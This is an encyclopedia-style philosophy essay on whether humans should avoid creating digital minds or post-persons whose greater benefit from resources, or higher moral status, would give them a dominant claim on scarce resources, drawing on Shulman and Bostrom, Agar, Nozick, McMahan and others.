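# Should we avoid creating beings who would have the strongest claim on scarce resources?

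## The argument and the terms it uses

A few writers in moral philosophy have discussed the idea that humans have reason not to create certain beings, because those beings would have a stronger claim than humans to scarce resources. The beings are imaginary for now, but they might be conscious machines or humans radically altered by technology. Their claim would be stronger because they would either benefit far more than humans can from food, energy or medicine, or matter more morally. The argument belongs to the part of ethics that asks whom we should bring into existence, which also deals with population size and our duties to future generations.

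Suppose a community has enough grain for its members and little to spare. It learns how to produce a new sort of creature, for whom one sack of grain does as much good as a thousand sacks do for anyone else. If the creature existed, decent people would find it hard to justify keeping the grain. They would rightly give it most of what they had, and they would go hungry. But nobody is forcing them to produce the creature, and it seems that they can avoid the loss, without wronging anyone, by not doing so.

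In steps, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans can create beings who gain far more from resources than humans do, or who matter more morally than humans do.
2. Once such beings exist, we would owe them most of our scarce resources.
3. Existing humans would then lose heavily, and nothing they received in return would make up for the loss.
4. No reason for creating such beings is strong enough to justify that loss.
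5. Therefore, we have moral reason not to create them.

### Where the argument comes from

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2020) state the argument briefly in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer and has interests of its own. Some digital minds might be vastly better than humans at getting well-being out of resources. Shulman and Bostrom write that one could argue we have reason not to create such minds because "they would have a dominant claim to scarce resources", and we would have to transfer resources to them, potentially all we have, at humanity's expense. They do not endorse this argument. They also present the opposite view, that a future without such minds would forfeit much of its possible value, and look for a compromise. They published the finished paper as a chapter of the Oxford collection *Rethinking Moral Status* (Shulman and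 Bostrom 2021).

Shulman and Bostrom credit the argument to the philosopher Nicholas Agar, whose 2010 book *Humanity's End* opposed the creation of "posthumans", beings whose capacities greatly exceed the human range. They say Agar gives us a moral reason that is "at least human-relative". A human-relative reason is one that humans have because they are humans, much as a parent has a reason to feed her own child that the neighbours do not share. An impartial observer might have no such reason to put our interests ahead of the posthumans'. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, Agar (2012) opposes creating a narrower class of beings, "post-persons", whose moral status is above that of persons. He calls post-persons "morally needy" and holds that we can prevent their needs from arising by not creating them. He therefore bases premise 2 on a being's moral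 status, whereas Shulman and Bostrom base it on how much a being gains from resources.

Both versions build on an older imaginary being, the "utility monster", which Nozick described in *Constraints and Animals*, an extract from his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He used it to attack utilitarianism, the theory that we should do whatever produces the greatest total well-being, or "utility". A utility monster gains enormously more utility from whatever others give up for it than they lose. Taking something from a human and giving it to the monster would therefore always increase total utility, so utilitarianism seems to require us to give up everything, including our lives. Nozick thought this was plainly unacceptable. He also suggested that humans may be "utility devourers" with respect to animals, always gaining more from an animal's sacrifice than the animal loses. He suspected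 that a morality that lets us sacrifice animals for this reason makes them too subordinate to us.

Nozick used the monster to test a theory and did not ask whether anyone should make one. Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped the modern study of population ethics, doubted that we can even imagine one. Stroppa reports in *The Monstrous Conclusion* that Parfit called the monster "a deep impossibility", since its life would have to be better than the laws of nature allow. Stroppa does not see why the laws of nature should set such a limit. Shulman and Bostrom answer more practically that evolution shaped human minds for reproduction, not well-being, and that engineers could build minds without our limits.

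Once people might actually build the monster, we can reverse Nozick's reasoning. He argued that the monster's claim is absurd, so the theory that grants it must be false. The argument about creation instead grants the claim, or a large part of it, and concludes that we had better not create the monster. Anyone who fully accepts Nozick's objection, and thinks the monster would have no special claim on us, will therefore reject premise 2, and the argument gives them no reason to avoid creating it. Shulman and Bostrom think that few of us can dismiss the concern so easily. They point out that even if nobody violates anyone's rights, beings who gain more could have stronger claims to state aid and natural resources, which would shrink the share that humans could defensibly keep.

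Creating a being also changes the population. In Nozick's case, as Stroppa observes, the population is fixed, because the monster and its victims already exist and the only question is who gets what. But in the next paragraph Nozick remarks that maximising total happiness means adding people as long as each newcomer's happiness is greater than the loss their presence causes others. Let *G* be the well-being in a new being's life and *L* what everyone else loses by its arrival. On the total view, according to which an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, creating the being is an improvement whenever *G* > *L*. For a utility monster, *G* is bound to far exceed *L*, so someone who holds the total view should, other things being equal, want to create one. Nozick did not connect the two paragraphs. Someone who makes the argument against creating such beings can accept that *G* exceeds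 *L*, but denies that this settles whether we should create them.

The argument about creation weighs a loss to people who already exist. This differs from Stroppa's puzzle, which is that on many theories, for any population, however large and happy, there is a better one consisting of a single monster. Stroppa's comparison need not involve harm to anyone, because the happy billions may never exist.

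### Benefit, status and claims

An early draft of *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* still spoke of digital "utility monsters". By the later draft Shulman and Bostrom had decided that the name was pejorative and potentially offensive, and they replaced it with two terms. A *super-beneficiary* is a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. A *super-patient* is a being with superhuman moral status, so that its interests count for more than equally strong human interests. (A "patient", in this sense, is anyone whose interests others ought to take into account, and need not be ill.)

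Agar uses the philosopher Allen Buchanan's definitions, on which a being has moral *standing* if it counts morally in its own right, and has a higher moral *status* than another being if it counts for more. A person and a dog both have standing, but most people think the person has the higher status.

An example shows the difference between super-beneficiaries and super-patients. Suppose a doctor has one dose of a drug. It would give Anna, a human, one more good year of life, or give Bel a hundred years, each as good as Anna's. Bel is a super-beneficiary. If Bel should get the dose, it is because Bel has more to gain, even if Bel matters no more than Anna. Now suppose the drug only takes away pain, and Anna and Cato are in the same pain for the same length of time. If Cato should still get the dose because of the kind of being Cato is, then Cato is a super-patient.

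Super-beneficiaries and super-patients can have equally strong claims in practice. Shelly Kagan, whose view Shulman and Bostrom describe, holds that we should weight each interest by the status of the being who has it. If *b* is the size of a benefit and *s* the status of whoever receives it, and both are 1 for Anna, then the moral weight of the benefit is *s* × *b*. Bel's benefit has a weight of 1 × 100, and an ordinary human benefit to a super-patient with a hundred times Anna's status has a weight of 100 × 1. On other views, status creates separate duties and constraints rather than multiplying the weight of interests. One example is a stricter ban on sacrificing the being for the sake of others. Cato could then have protections that Bel lacks, however much Bel stands to gain. Super-patients are also more controversial than super-beneficiaries, who need no more status than a human has,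 because some philosophers hold that humans already have full moral status and that nothing could exceed it.

Efficiency here means how much well-being a being gains from additional resources. A blissful creature who needed nothing more would have no claim on them. Chappell, in *Negative Utility Monsters*, defines the utility monster as a being more efficient than ordinary people at converting resources into well-being, "with no upper limit". Shulman and Bostrom's definition of a super-beneficiary has no such clause, so a super-beneficiary might stop benefiting at some point and leave the remaining resources for humans. Premise 2 is therefore safer if it refers to most resources rather than all.

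It also matters whether the demand comes from one being or many. David Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate the two. They define super-beneficiaries as individuals, but then list the speed at which digital minds could multiply as one way to become a super-beneficiary. The objection is fair, because a mind does not benefit more from a unit of electricity when a billion others like it exist. A billion digital minds with ordinary human needs would put great strain on human resources, and the argument might apply to them too, but none of them would be a super-beneficiary.

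A *claim* is a moral demand on others for a resource, and they wrong the claimant if they ignore it without good reason. Someone can benefit from a resource without having a claim to it, as when a thief gets more pleasure from a bicycle than its owner did. Premise 2 therefore needs a principle that connects benefit or status to what we owe, and people who agree about how much a super-beneficiary would gain can still disagree about that principle.

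### Three distinctions

Whether to create such beings is a different question from how to treat them once they exist. Shulman and Bostrom take the two separately, and the argument depends on their having different answers. It holds that we would owe a great deal to super-beneficiaries who exist, and that this is a reason not to create them. Similarly, most people think that a couple have no duty to conceive a fifth child, but would owe the child a great deal if they did. Nor can the couple cancel that obligation in advance. Nozick imagined parents who will have an additional child only if they may dispose of it at the age of three, and who argue that three years of life are better for the child than none. He rejects this argument because a child, once it exists, has claims that hold even against parents who had it in order to violate them. If the same is true of super-beneficiaries, we could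 not avoid their claims by deciding before we create them that they will get nothing.

A loss that the powerful impose unjustly is also different from a loss that morality itself requires. Science fiction usually depicts the unjust kind, in which superior beings overrun or enslave us, and Agar notes that the political theorist Francis Fukuyama has a serious version of the same worry. Agar sets this worry aside by assuming an orderly transition in which post-persons never abuse their power and treat ordinary persons exactly as they deserve. Ordinary persons still lose, because what they deserve has changed. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, calls this a "meta-harm", the harm of becoming more liable to harms that others may permissibly inflict.

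Agar argues that people can accept a loss as just and still object to the choices that led to it. He compares the case with climate change. Suppose a perfectly fair procedure distributes the land and food that remain on a warmer planet. Those who get none have no complaint against the procedure, but they can complain about the earlier choices that made food so scarce. In the same way, he argues, ordinary persons could not complain about what post-persons rightly decided, but they could complain about whoever chose to create post-persons.

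The argument therefore differs from a fear of conquest. People who fear conquest can try keeping the new beings weak or under guard, or making sure they have good characters, but none of these measures removes a just claim. A helpless super-beneficiary would gain as much from the grain as a powerful one. Morally good villagers would give up their grain sooner than selfish ones, because the loss comes from people doing what they ought to do. Selfish villagers would keep the grain, but they would wrong the creature they made. Shulman and Bostrom see the same dilemma on a larger scale, where failing to respect the interests of such minds could be a moral catastrophe and respecting them naively could be a disaster for humanity.

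Philosophers call a reason *pro tanto* if it has weight but other reasons can outweigh it, and *decisive* if no opposing reason outweighs it. For example, a promise to meet a friend gives one a pro tanto reason to go, but a medical emergency on the way outweighs it. Douglas also distinguishes between compensating a harm and outweighing it. A harm is *compensated* when the person who suffers it also receives benefits that leave her no worse off overall. According to premise 3, this would not happen. A harm is *outweighed* when there are stronger reasons for the act that causes it, even if the person who suffers it gets nothing. According to premise 4, there are no such reasons.

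The first three premises are enough for a pro tanto reason against creating such beings, provided that making existing people much worse off counts against an act. The reason becomes decisive only when the fourth premise is added. In their sentence, Shulman and Bostrom refer only to having "reason not to create" super-beneficiaries, and someone could accept that and still favor creating them. Agar concludes that creating post-persons is wrong. For that step he relies on the claim that we have no obligation to create them, and Douglas replies that we may have good reasons to do things we have no obligation to do.

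## Beings that gain more from the same resources

According to premise 1, humans can create beings who gain far more from resources than humans do, or who matter more morally. We can set moral status aside for now. Whether a being could get many times more well-being than a human does from the same energy, money or medicine depends partly on engineering and partly on what well-being is. Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families. According to *hedonism*, a life goes well for someone to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. On *preference* theories, it goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. On *objective list* theories, certain goods, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, make a life better, and not only because the person enjoys or wants them.

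Shulman and Bostrom describe nine paths by which a digital mind could become a super-beneficiary. A few work only on one family of theories, and others work on nearly all. They think that having so many paths makes it more likely that at least one works, which seems right. But the paths are not independent, because they all require that a computer can have well-being, and a good argument that it cannot would rule them all out.

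### Lives that cost less

The simplest way for a being to gain more from the same resources is to need less to live. A digital mind does not need a house or a car, and it does not age or catch diseases. Shulman and Bostrom expect the hardware that runs it to become much cheaper than keeping a human body alive. In their hypothetical example, the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of life instead of one. If a month of life is worth as much to each mind as it is to the human, the energy does 120 times as much good when the minds get it. This calculation does not depend on any particular theory of well-being, since a life that uses few resources can contain pleasure, satisfied wants or friendship just as one that uses many can.

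The figure of 120 is only an illustration. Mathers complains that Shulman and Bostrom give hardly any evidence for the claim behind it, beyond a remark about falling hardware prices. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts about digital minds, and at least one suggested assuming that such minds will at first need about as much energy as we do to produce consciousness. In that case, their early advantage would have to come from not needing the other things a human life requires, such as farming, heating and transport. That advantage could still be large, but nobody has measured it.

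A second way to gain more from the same resources is to think faster. Computers run at gigahertz rates, millions of times faster than neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that a digital mind could think at least thousands of times faster than a human. It would then experience thousands of years in one calendar year. They hold that the benefit of a longer life should be measured in experienced years, though a participant in the survey thought that calendar time might matter instead.

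Running a digital mind twice as fast takes roughly twice the hardware, and more than that near the limits of the technology, so speed does not make a year of experience any cheaper. It does let one individual use more resources. A rich human soon runs out of ways to buy more life, and her second million does less for her than her first, but a digital mind with twice the money can live through about twice as much.

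Shulman and Bostrom also list reproductive capacity. Humans take nine months to produce a baby, whereas a computer can copy a fully developed mind as soon as hardware is available, so the number of minds could grow exponentially. If people kept making copies until a mind earned no more than it cost to run, wages might fall below what a human needs to survive, and the demand for public support would have no practical limit. Owners might also delete old versions and replace them with better ones. Huge numbers of minds that could have lived for centuries would then live for only days, and each might have a strong claim to more time. But as Mathers objected, this path adds minds without making any of them a super-beneficiary.

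### Lives that go better

Beings could also gain more from the same resources by having better lives. Natural selection shaped humans for reproduction, not well-being, so our pleasures are limited. Food pleases us less once we have eaten, we get bored, and we build up tolerance. The pleasure of outranking other people is scarce because not everyone can have high status. An engineer who built a mind from scratch could leave out these limits, so that the mind spent much more of its time in pleasant states that humans reach only briefly. Shulman and Bostrom call this hedonic skew. Technology might do something similar for humans, but it could require brain surgery or elaborate drugs, and a drastic change might destroy parts of our nature that we value.

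Mathers worries that a mind that never tired of a pleasure might repeat it for ever. A hedonist need not object to this, provided that something keeps the machine running. On some objective list theories, however, the best lives balance several goods. Boredom is then useful because it moves us from one good to the next, and a mind without it might have a worse life than a human.

A digital mind might also have a wider hedonic range because it could enjoy pleasures more intense than any human brain can produce, though this is more speculative. The argument is again evolutionary. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose every chance of having offspring, while no single meal or mating improves its reproductive prospects nearly as much per second. Selection may therefore have favored more intense pain than pleasure, and an engineer could build a mind whose best moments were as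 good as our worst torments are bad. This makes it plausible that pleasures more intense than ours are possible, but it doesn't establish how much more intense they could be.

Both of these paths assume that pleasure contributes to well-being, as hedonism and many objective list theories hold. On a preference theory, one could instead build a mind with preferences that take very few resources to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom give the examples of a preference that at least fourteen stars exist and a preference that someone presses a certain red button at least once. On some accounts, having a preference is just a matter of how a system pursues goals, so such a mind might not even need to be conscious. But when Caviola and Saad asked how likely it is that a computer without subjective experience could have well-being, the median answer was 10%.

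Many preference theorists would also not count a wish about fourteen stars. Some exclude unreasonable preferences, such as a man's obsession with counting the blades of grass on the lawns of Princeton. Others count a preference only if the subject endorses it, or if it comes with feelings such as joy and stress. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a designer could meet such conditions by giving the mind ordinary desires, such as for love, knowledge or company, and satisfying them in virtual reality using few resources.

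The minds in the trivial cases also have no claim on scarce resources. A mind that wants only for fourteen stars to exist already has all it wants and has no use for our grain. To have a claim, it would need a steady supply of new desires, each of which takes some resources to satisfy but far fewer than ours do.

The same question arises about objective goods. A superintelligent machine might know more than any human, and a machine with perfect moral motivation might never do wrong. If friendship consists of loyalty, mutual understanding and shared history, digital minds might have more and deeper friendships than we do. They might also achieve more, by pursuing more elaborate plans without getting tired or distracted. All of this would make them very well off on an objective list theory, although Mathers asks whether a mind that excelled at one good would have much of the others. But these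 goods support a claim on resources only where additional resources would produce more of them, and a machine that never does wrong can use as little electricity as one that does.

A related theory equates well-being with flourishing, or exercising the capacities characteristic of one's kind. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could flourish at least as much as humans, but concede that it is less clear what flourishing radically more would mean.

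The well-being that resources produce may also depend on the size of the minds they support. Suppose that a mind needing *c* units of resources to build and run has well-being *c*ᵏ. Then *R* units support *R*/*c* such minds, with a total well-being of (*R*/*c*) × *c*ᵏ = *R* × *c*ᵏ⁻¹. This total is highest with a vast number of tiny minds if *k* is less than 1, and with a few giant ones if *k* is greater than 1. Human-sized minds would be best only if the relation between resources and well-being changed at about our size. Shulman and Bostrom find such a coincidence suspicious, although it would be less surprising on a theory that defines well-being by reference to human life. They add that even a mind of the right size could have a better structure. For example, much of our cortex processes detailed visual information, yet blind people seem just as aware as anyone else.

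### Comparing one mind with another

All these cases rest on the claim that one being gains more than another, which is easiest to judge when both gain the same sort of thing. If a digital mind is a faithful copy of a human brain, an extra year for it is plausibly worth about as much as an extra year for a human. Comparing the strength of two desires, or of two pleasures, is much harder when the minds that have them differ.

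The comparison problem most affects preference strength, the one path not yet discussed. Economists represent a person's preferences by a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Suppose that Anna likes tea better than coffee and coffee better than water, and does not care whether she gets coffee for certain or an even chance of tea or water. Assigning 1 to tea, ½ to coffee and 0 to water describes her choices, but so does assigning 1,000, 500 and 0. In general, if *u* describes someone's choices, then *au* + *b* describes the same choices for any positive *a* and any *b*. Anna's choices therefore cannot show that she wants tea a thousand times more than someone else does.

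We might put everyone on the same scale, for example by giving each person's worst outcome a 0 and their best a 1. But this rules out nearly all possibility of superhuman desires by stipulation. Shulman and Bostrom object that a digital thermostat, if it counts as having preferences, could get the same weight as a human, and that the method ignores the emotions we ordinarily use to judge how much someone wants something. They also doubt that powerful parties would agree to cooperate if their preferences got no more weight than those of the weak. Weighting preferences by bargaining power would solve that problem, but it comes close to the principle that might makes right. These objections to equal scaling are fair, but they do not show that a digital mind could want something more strongly than any human does, and Mathers is right that Shulman and Bostrom hardly argue for this.

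Mathers has a similar doubt about pleasure. He suspects that the best way to compare pleasures in different minds implies that the most intense pleasure is equally intense in every conscious mind. If so, no being's hedonic range could extend beyond ours. A commenter on his post gave a counterexample to the simple version of this idea. Suppose my worst suffering is 20 times as intense as my greatest pleasure, and your worst suffering is 40 times as intense as your greatest pleasure. If our greatest pleasures are equally intense, your worst suffering is twice as intense as mine, so we cannot be equal in both. Mathers conceded that this probably defeats the simple version, and did not know whether a better one was available.

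The commenter also proposed a way of comparing minds without assuming equal maxima. We would change a digital copy of a human brain in small steps, each of which clearly makes some experience more intense, until we had a mind that feels more than the human does. But we may not be able to work out from these steps *how many times* more it feels, and the argument depends on having something like a number, since it involves weighing one being's gain against many people's losses. The method also works best for minds that resemble ours. *The (Ψ) Interspecific Affect GPT*, a forum post about comparing animal species, likewise uses human feeling as its reference point. A machine built on very different principles may have no states that we could place on such a scale.

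Pleasure may also have a ceiling. If a pleasure's intensity is how much of the mind it takes over, then a pleasure that fills someone's whole attention is as intense as pleasure can be. Shulman and Bostrom answer that a larger mind might still contain more of this maximal pleasure, as a larger room can contain more light of the same brightness. That depends on whether consciousness comes in amounts, which is controversial. On present evidence, arguments that rely on cost and speed are safer than those that rely on superhuman pleasure or desire.

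### One great beneficiary or many modest ones

In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (2004) objects that we cannot imagine, even dimly, how good the life of Nozick's utility monster would have to be. If giving one being all of mankind's resources would produce the greatest total happiness, that being's life must be worth more than all the other lives put together, and "millions of times as much worth living" as other people's lives. Parfit thinks we cannot test a moral principle by applying it to a case we cannot imagine.

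Parfit contrasts this utility monster with an enormous population whose lives contain only "muzak and potatoes" and so are barely worth living. He calls this population another utility monster, and says that it *can* be imagined, because we know roughly what one such life would be like and only have to suppose that there are very many of them.

Stroppa is not convinced by the contrast, since other philosophers have argued that we cannot imagine such numbers of people either. He also points out that the monster's life could be quite ordinary if, as some views hold, the same good experience keeps its value however long it goes on. A fast digital mind could have a life of this kind, with a million years of pleasant afternoons. Philosophers dispute whether that life would be millions of times better than ours, since some think that beyond a certain point, making a happy life longer does not make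 it better.

The argument about creation does not need Parfit's monster. Suppose there are a million digital minds, each with a life about as good as a happy human's but needing 1/120 of the energy. Such lives are not hard to imagine, yet as long as any of these minds is short of energy, a unit of energy does 120 times as much good for that mind as for a human. Premise 1 is therefore most plausible when it refers to many beings who each gain moderately more from resources.

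This makes it more important to distinguish efficiency from numbers. Suppose a unit of energy gives a human one good month. In one world, a billion digital minds need as much energy as humans do. Their total well-being is large, but another unit of energy would benefit them no more than it would benefit us. In a second world, there are only a thousand digital minds, but they need 1/120 as much energy. Their total well-being is far smaller, but they gain more from another unit than any human could. Only the second world contains super-beneficiaries. Mathers adds that large numbers are not evidence that digital minds are more efficient even as a group. He allows that Shulman and Bostrom may simply have put the passage about reproduction under the wrong heading. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin, who draw on the same list, discuss population growth separately from how much an individual digital mind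 could gain or lose.

We may not know whether a system is one being or many. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller 2026) gives the example of one model on one cluster of chips that holds conversations as a hundred different virtual friends. The model may be a single subject, which may have a hundred times as much experience as a human in the same hour, or there may be a hundred subjects, who may each be quite ordinary. Shiller counts a hundred in his estimate because he counts minds by the social or economic roles they fill. The count affects who has a claim and how large each claim is, but it need not affect how much well-being a unit of energy produces, provided that we can add up well-being across subjects.

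### What experts expected in 2025

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 experts on AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The remaining four claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and told participants to consider only systems whose capacity for well-being is at least roughly equal to a human's.

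The median participant gave a probability of 90% that such minds are possible in principle and 73% that someone will eventually create one. The median probability of one being created was 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who take digital minds seriously. Most participants had some connection to communities that do, such as effective altruism or AI safety. These are the estimates of people who had thought about the subject, and we should not treat them as the view of scientists or philosophers in general.

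Participants also estimated how fast digital minds' collective capacity for well-being would grow, assuming that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median estimates were that this capacity would match that of a thousand humans within one year of the first digital mind, a million within two years, a billion within five and a trillion within ten. A minority expected much slower growth, which raised the mean estimate for a billion humans to 89 years, even though Caviola and Saad left out everyone who answered "never". One participant noted that the assumption favors fast growth, since if someone can build a digital mind by 2040, more are probably easy to build.

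Shiller instead projects demand for AI products and the supply of computer chips, and concludes that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. He warns that the true figure could differ by several orders of magnitude. He also defines digital minds more loosely, as systems that show traits such as stable goals, personality and general intelligence, and leaves open whether they feel anything.

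The experts were far more doubtful about individual super-beneficiaries. Caviola and Saad asked them what share of all digital well-being, ten years after the first digital mind, would belong to minds with over a thousand times the capacity of a typical human. The most common answer was 0%, the median was 7.5%, and the mean was 23.1%. Doubters thought that ten years was too short, that companies would have little reason to build such minds, or that well-being would grow more slowly than computing power. Some questioned whether "a thousand times the capacity" meant anything. Participants also gave reasons to expect a larger share, such as faster hardware and the possibility that humans are already super-beneficiaries compared with insects. Caviola and Saad note that few of the skeptics addressed the published arguments for such minds, and they cannot tell whether the skeptics had rejected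 those arguments or not come across them.

These answers are evidence against the early arrival of a mind with a giant capacity for well-being, but they have little bearing on minds that need fewer resources. Caviola and Saad asked about each mind's capacity for well-being, whereas Shulman and Bostrom define super-beneficiaries by how much well-being they get from resources. A mind with an ordinary human capacity for well-being that ran on a hundredth of the energy a human uses would be a super-beneficiary by Shulman and Bostrom's definition, but it would not have counted towards the 7.5%.

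## Moral status above that of persons

Premise 1 could also be true because of moral status. Even if nobody could build a being who got more from a sack of grain than a human does, humans might still create super-patients, who would matter more than humans do. Most people would probably agree with Agar that a sheep given the mental powers of a human would deserve the moral protections due to persons. It is much less clear that any change could raise a person's status in the same way.

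### Personhood as a threshold

In *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009) and a later book, Allen Buchanan doubts that any change could give a being a higher moral status than persons have. Following Kant, he thinks that a being is a person if it can reason about what to do, or can hold others accountable and answer for its own conduct. In his view, any being with this capacity has full moral status, and a greater capacity does not raise that status. In *Can There Be Post-Persons and What Can We Learn From Considering Their Possibility?*, Neiders (2015) compares moral status to a driving licence, which gives a poor driver the same right to use the road as an excellent one.

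Buchanan's "moral equality assumption" is that all who have the characteristics sufficient for being a person have the same moral status. This view explains why humans are moral equals even though some reason far better than others. Buchanan thinks improving a person's reasoning would produce an enhanced person, not a being with higher moral status.

Buchanan also challenges his opponents to describe what would qualify a being for a higher status. He grants that we should not "confuse a failure of imagination with conceptual incoherence", but he finds the claim unconvincing without such a description.

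Agar accepts the Kantian account of personhood for the sake of argument and tries to show that it leaves room for post-persons. He first argues that crossing one threshold does not rule out a higher one. He borrows Thomas Douglas's distinction between strong and weak thresholds. Beyond a *strong* threshold, no improvement in the relevant capacities changes moral status. Beyond a *weak* threshold, moderate improvements do not change it, but much larger ones could.

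Agar illustrates weak thresholds with a language school that sorts its students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish. Two intermediate students may differ a good deal, because one barely qualified for the class and the other just missed the advanced one. The school still teaches them together, but a student who improves enough moves up. Personhood might work the same way. If "moderate" improvements cover the whole range of human ability, all human persons are equal in moral status whether the threshold is strong or weak.

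Agar is right that human equality does not settle the matter, since no human reasons far above the human range. But the school has an advanced class because advanced students need different lessons, and Agar needs a similar reason why much better reasoning would call for different moral treatment. Neiders suspects him of simply stipulating a new kind of threshold, and thinks the answer depends on whether the capacity that makes someone a person is all-or-nothing. On the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account, for example, a person can have desires about her own desires, as when a smoker wishes she did not want cigarettes. Having more of this ability would not seem to make her a different kind of being. Neiders leaves open whether practical reasoning is like this.

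### Degrees of inviolability

Kantians often say that persons are inviolable, meaning that others may not sacrifice them for someone else's benefit. If this protection were complete, a post-person could not have more of it. Agar answers with an argument from McMahan's *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), which uses the term "supra-persons" for beings far above us. McMahan points out that few people believe in complete protection, since most would accept killing one innocent person if nothing else could prevent the murder of a very large number of others.

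McMahan also thinks that absolute bans are arbitrary. Someone who bans torture absolutely may accept an act that falls just short of torture to prevent a catastrophe, but must reject the mildest torture, which is only slightly worse for its victim, even to prevent a far worse catastrophe. McMahan thinks that so much should not depend on such a small difference, and concludes that all beings are violable, but to very different degrees.

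Suppose killing one innocent person is permissible only if it prevents the wrongful killing of about 1,000 others. McMahan finds it plausible that we could also kill this person to save 900 supra-persons. Killing one supra-person, however, might be permissible only if it saved more than 1,000 ordinary people, perhaps 1,100 or even 2,000, which would make supra-persons less violable than we are.

However, McMahan assumes that supra-persons live much longer than we do and have a greater capacity for well-being. Saving 900 of them might save more well-being than saving 1,000 humans, which could explain his numbers without any difference in status. To test for status, we should imagine supra-persons who think far better than we do but whose lives are no longer or happier than ours. It is then much less obvious that saving 900 of them would outweigh saving 1,000 humans.

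Neiders objects that a rule can have exceptions without inviolability coming in degrees. Everyone might have the same protection, which can be overridden when 1,000 lives are at stake. He is right, but Agar only needs to show that more protection than ours is *possible*. If protection can be overridden when enough lives are at stake, we can coherently suppose that the number required is higher for some beings than for others.

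McMahan suspects that Buchanan is right about merely increasing the capacities we already have. Humans seem to have a higher status than animals because we have different kinds of capacities, even if these emerged through gradual improvements in what our ancestors had. So he looks for capacities that might emerge in supra-persons in the same way. One is free will in the strong, "libertarian" sense, which many philosophers think humans lack. People have often said that free will raises us above animals. If they were right about its importance but wrong that we have it, supra-persons who had it could have a higher status than we do. He also imagines beings who experience other people's mental states while reflecting on them from their own point of view, which might make them better moral agents than empathy makes us.

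McMahan admits that these speculations prove nothing, and the free will example is open to an objection. Anyone who bases human status on free will, and then decides that humans lack it, must either find another basis or give up the claim that humans have that status. If she finds another basis, it is unclear why free will should add anything further. Still, McMahan has described capacities that we lack and that could matter morally, which is part of what Buchanan asked for. McMahan also distrusts, as "too congenial to be true", the idea that the only important threshold lies just beneath us.

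### A status we could not describe

Agar thinks that Buchanan's demand for a description is the most serious obstacle, and tries to explain why we cannot meet it. He assumes that some capacity for reasoning would make a being a post-person, just as a capacity for reasoning makes us persons. He says that anyone who properly understands a way of reasoning can do it, at least slowly and with mistakes. Similarly, someone who really understands the proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result in logic, can write out its main steps as well as state the theorem. Anyone who properly understood how post-persons reason could therefore reason that way, and would be a post-person, though perhaps not a very clever one. If so, we should expect ordinary persons to be unable to describe what gives post-persons their status, even if post-persons are possible.

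The weak step in Agar's argument is the inference that we cannot describe a capacity we cannot understand. We can often describe an ability we lack. A person without perfect pitch knows that some people can name a note by ear, and can see why this is useful to a musician. Agar allows that we can easily imagine someone reading the twenty-volume *Oxford English Dictionary* in minutes. Buchanan asked what the higher threshold would be like, and someone could answer him by describing a capacity they lack and explaining why it matters. We should also expect to be unable to do this if no higher status exists. Agar accepts this, so his explanation removes an objection to post-persons but gives no reason to believe in them.

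He suggests that we could get around our limits by deferring to beings who do not share them. It still seems absurd to him that 0.999… equals 1, but he believes it because better mathematicians say so. He thinks we should similarly trust sincere and far more intelligent beings on questions of moral status. He relies on the philosopher Michael Smith, who holds that true moral claims are those that people would accept if they were ideally rational and informed. Cognitively enhanced beings would be closer to that ideal than we are, though they would not reach it.

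David Wasserman considers this faith in moral expertise extreme, even for someone who believes in moral truths. He points out that Smith cites only the gradual agreement people have reached on matters such as slavery, women's rights and democracy. They reached it largely by arguing with one another, and nobody had to accept an answer they could not, even in principle, understand. Neiders adds that a student may come to understand her teacher's proof, whereas on Agar's account we could never understand why post-persons rank above us. He also asks how we would recognize beings whose moral judgment deserved our trust.

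Mathematicians also have nothing to gain if 0.999… equals 1, while post-persons would be ranking themselves. McMahan suspects that humans place themselves at the top out of conceit or self-interest, and we could reasonably suspect the same of post-persons. Wasserman doubts that they would reach such a conclusion in good faith. Nobody can consult them yet, so Agar has to predict what they would say, and he bases his prediction on the moral statuses we already recognize.

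### From three categories to a fourth

Agar begins by distinguishing capacities that have an upper limit from those that do not. Someone could in principle know all the words and grammar of English, and nobody could know the language better than that. Mathematics has no such limit, because there are always more truths to discover. He thinks practical reasoning is more like mathematics, so the possible improvements beyond the human level are endless.

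Below that level, he finds three moral statuses. Rocks have zero status, sentient animals such as sheep and toads have some, and persons have more. Since this limited range of mental powers contains three statuses, he thinks the far larger range above us probably contains others. He calls the argument moderately strong and compares it with the reasoning of scientists who search for intelligent life on other planets, although they have only one example of a planet with intelligent life and he has three moral statuses.

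Agar's three categories probably do not amount to three moral statuses. A rock has zero status because it does not count morally, so only two of his categories contain beings that count. The number also depends on one's theory. Someone who thinks that animals matter to many different degrees will find many statuses below persons. In *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, Lloyd (2021) argues that all or almost all animals, including humans, have the same status, which leaves only one above zero. Agar's evidence therefore consists partly of claims that his opponents dispute.

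Neiders points out that each step in the series involves something new. Sheep matter more than rocks because they can feel. Persons matter more than sheep because they can do something of a different kind, such as answer for their actions, and not because they feel more. If the series continues, we should expect a fourth status to require another new kind of capacity. The endless room for better practical reasoning would then be irrelevant. Neiders also doubts that the room is endless. If a perfect reasoner is someone who always makes the best decision in a particular area, given a particular set of values, then nobody could reason better in that area.

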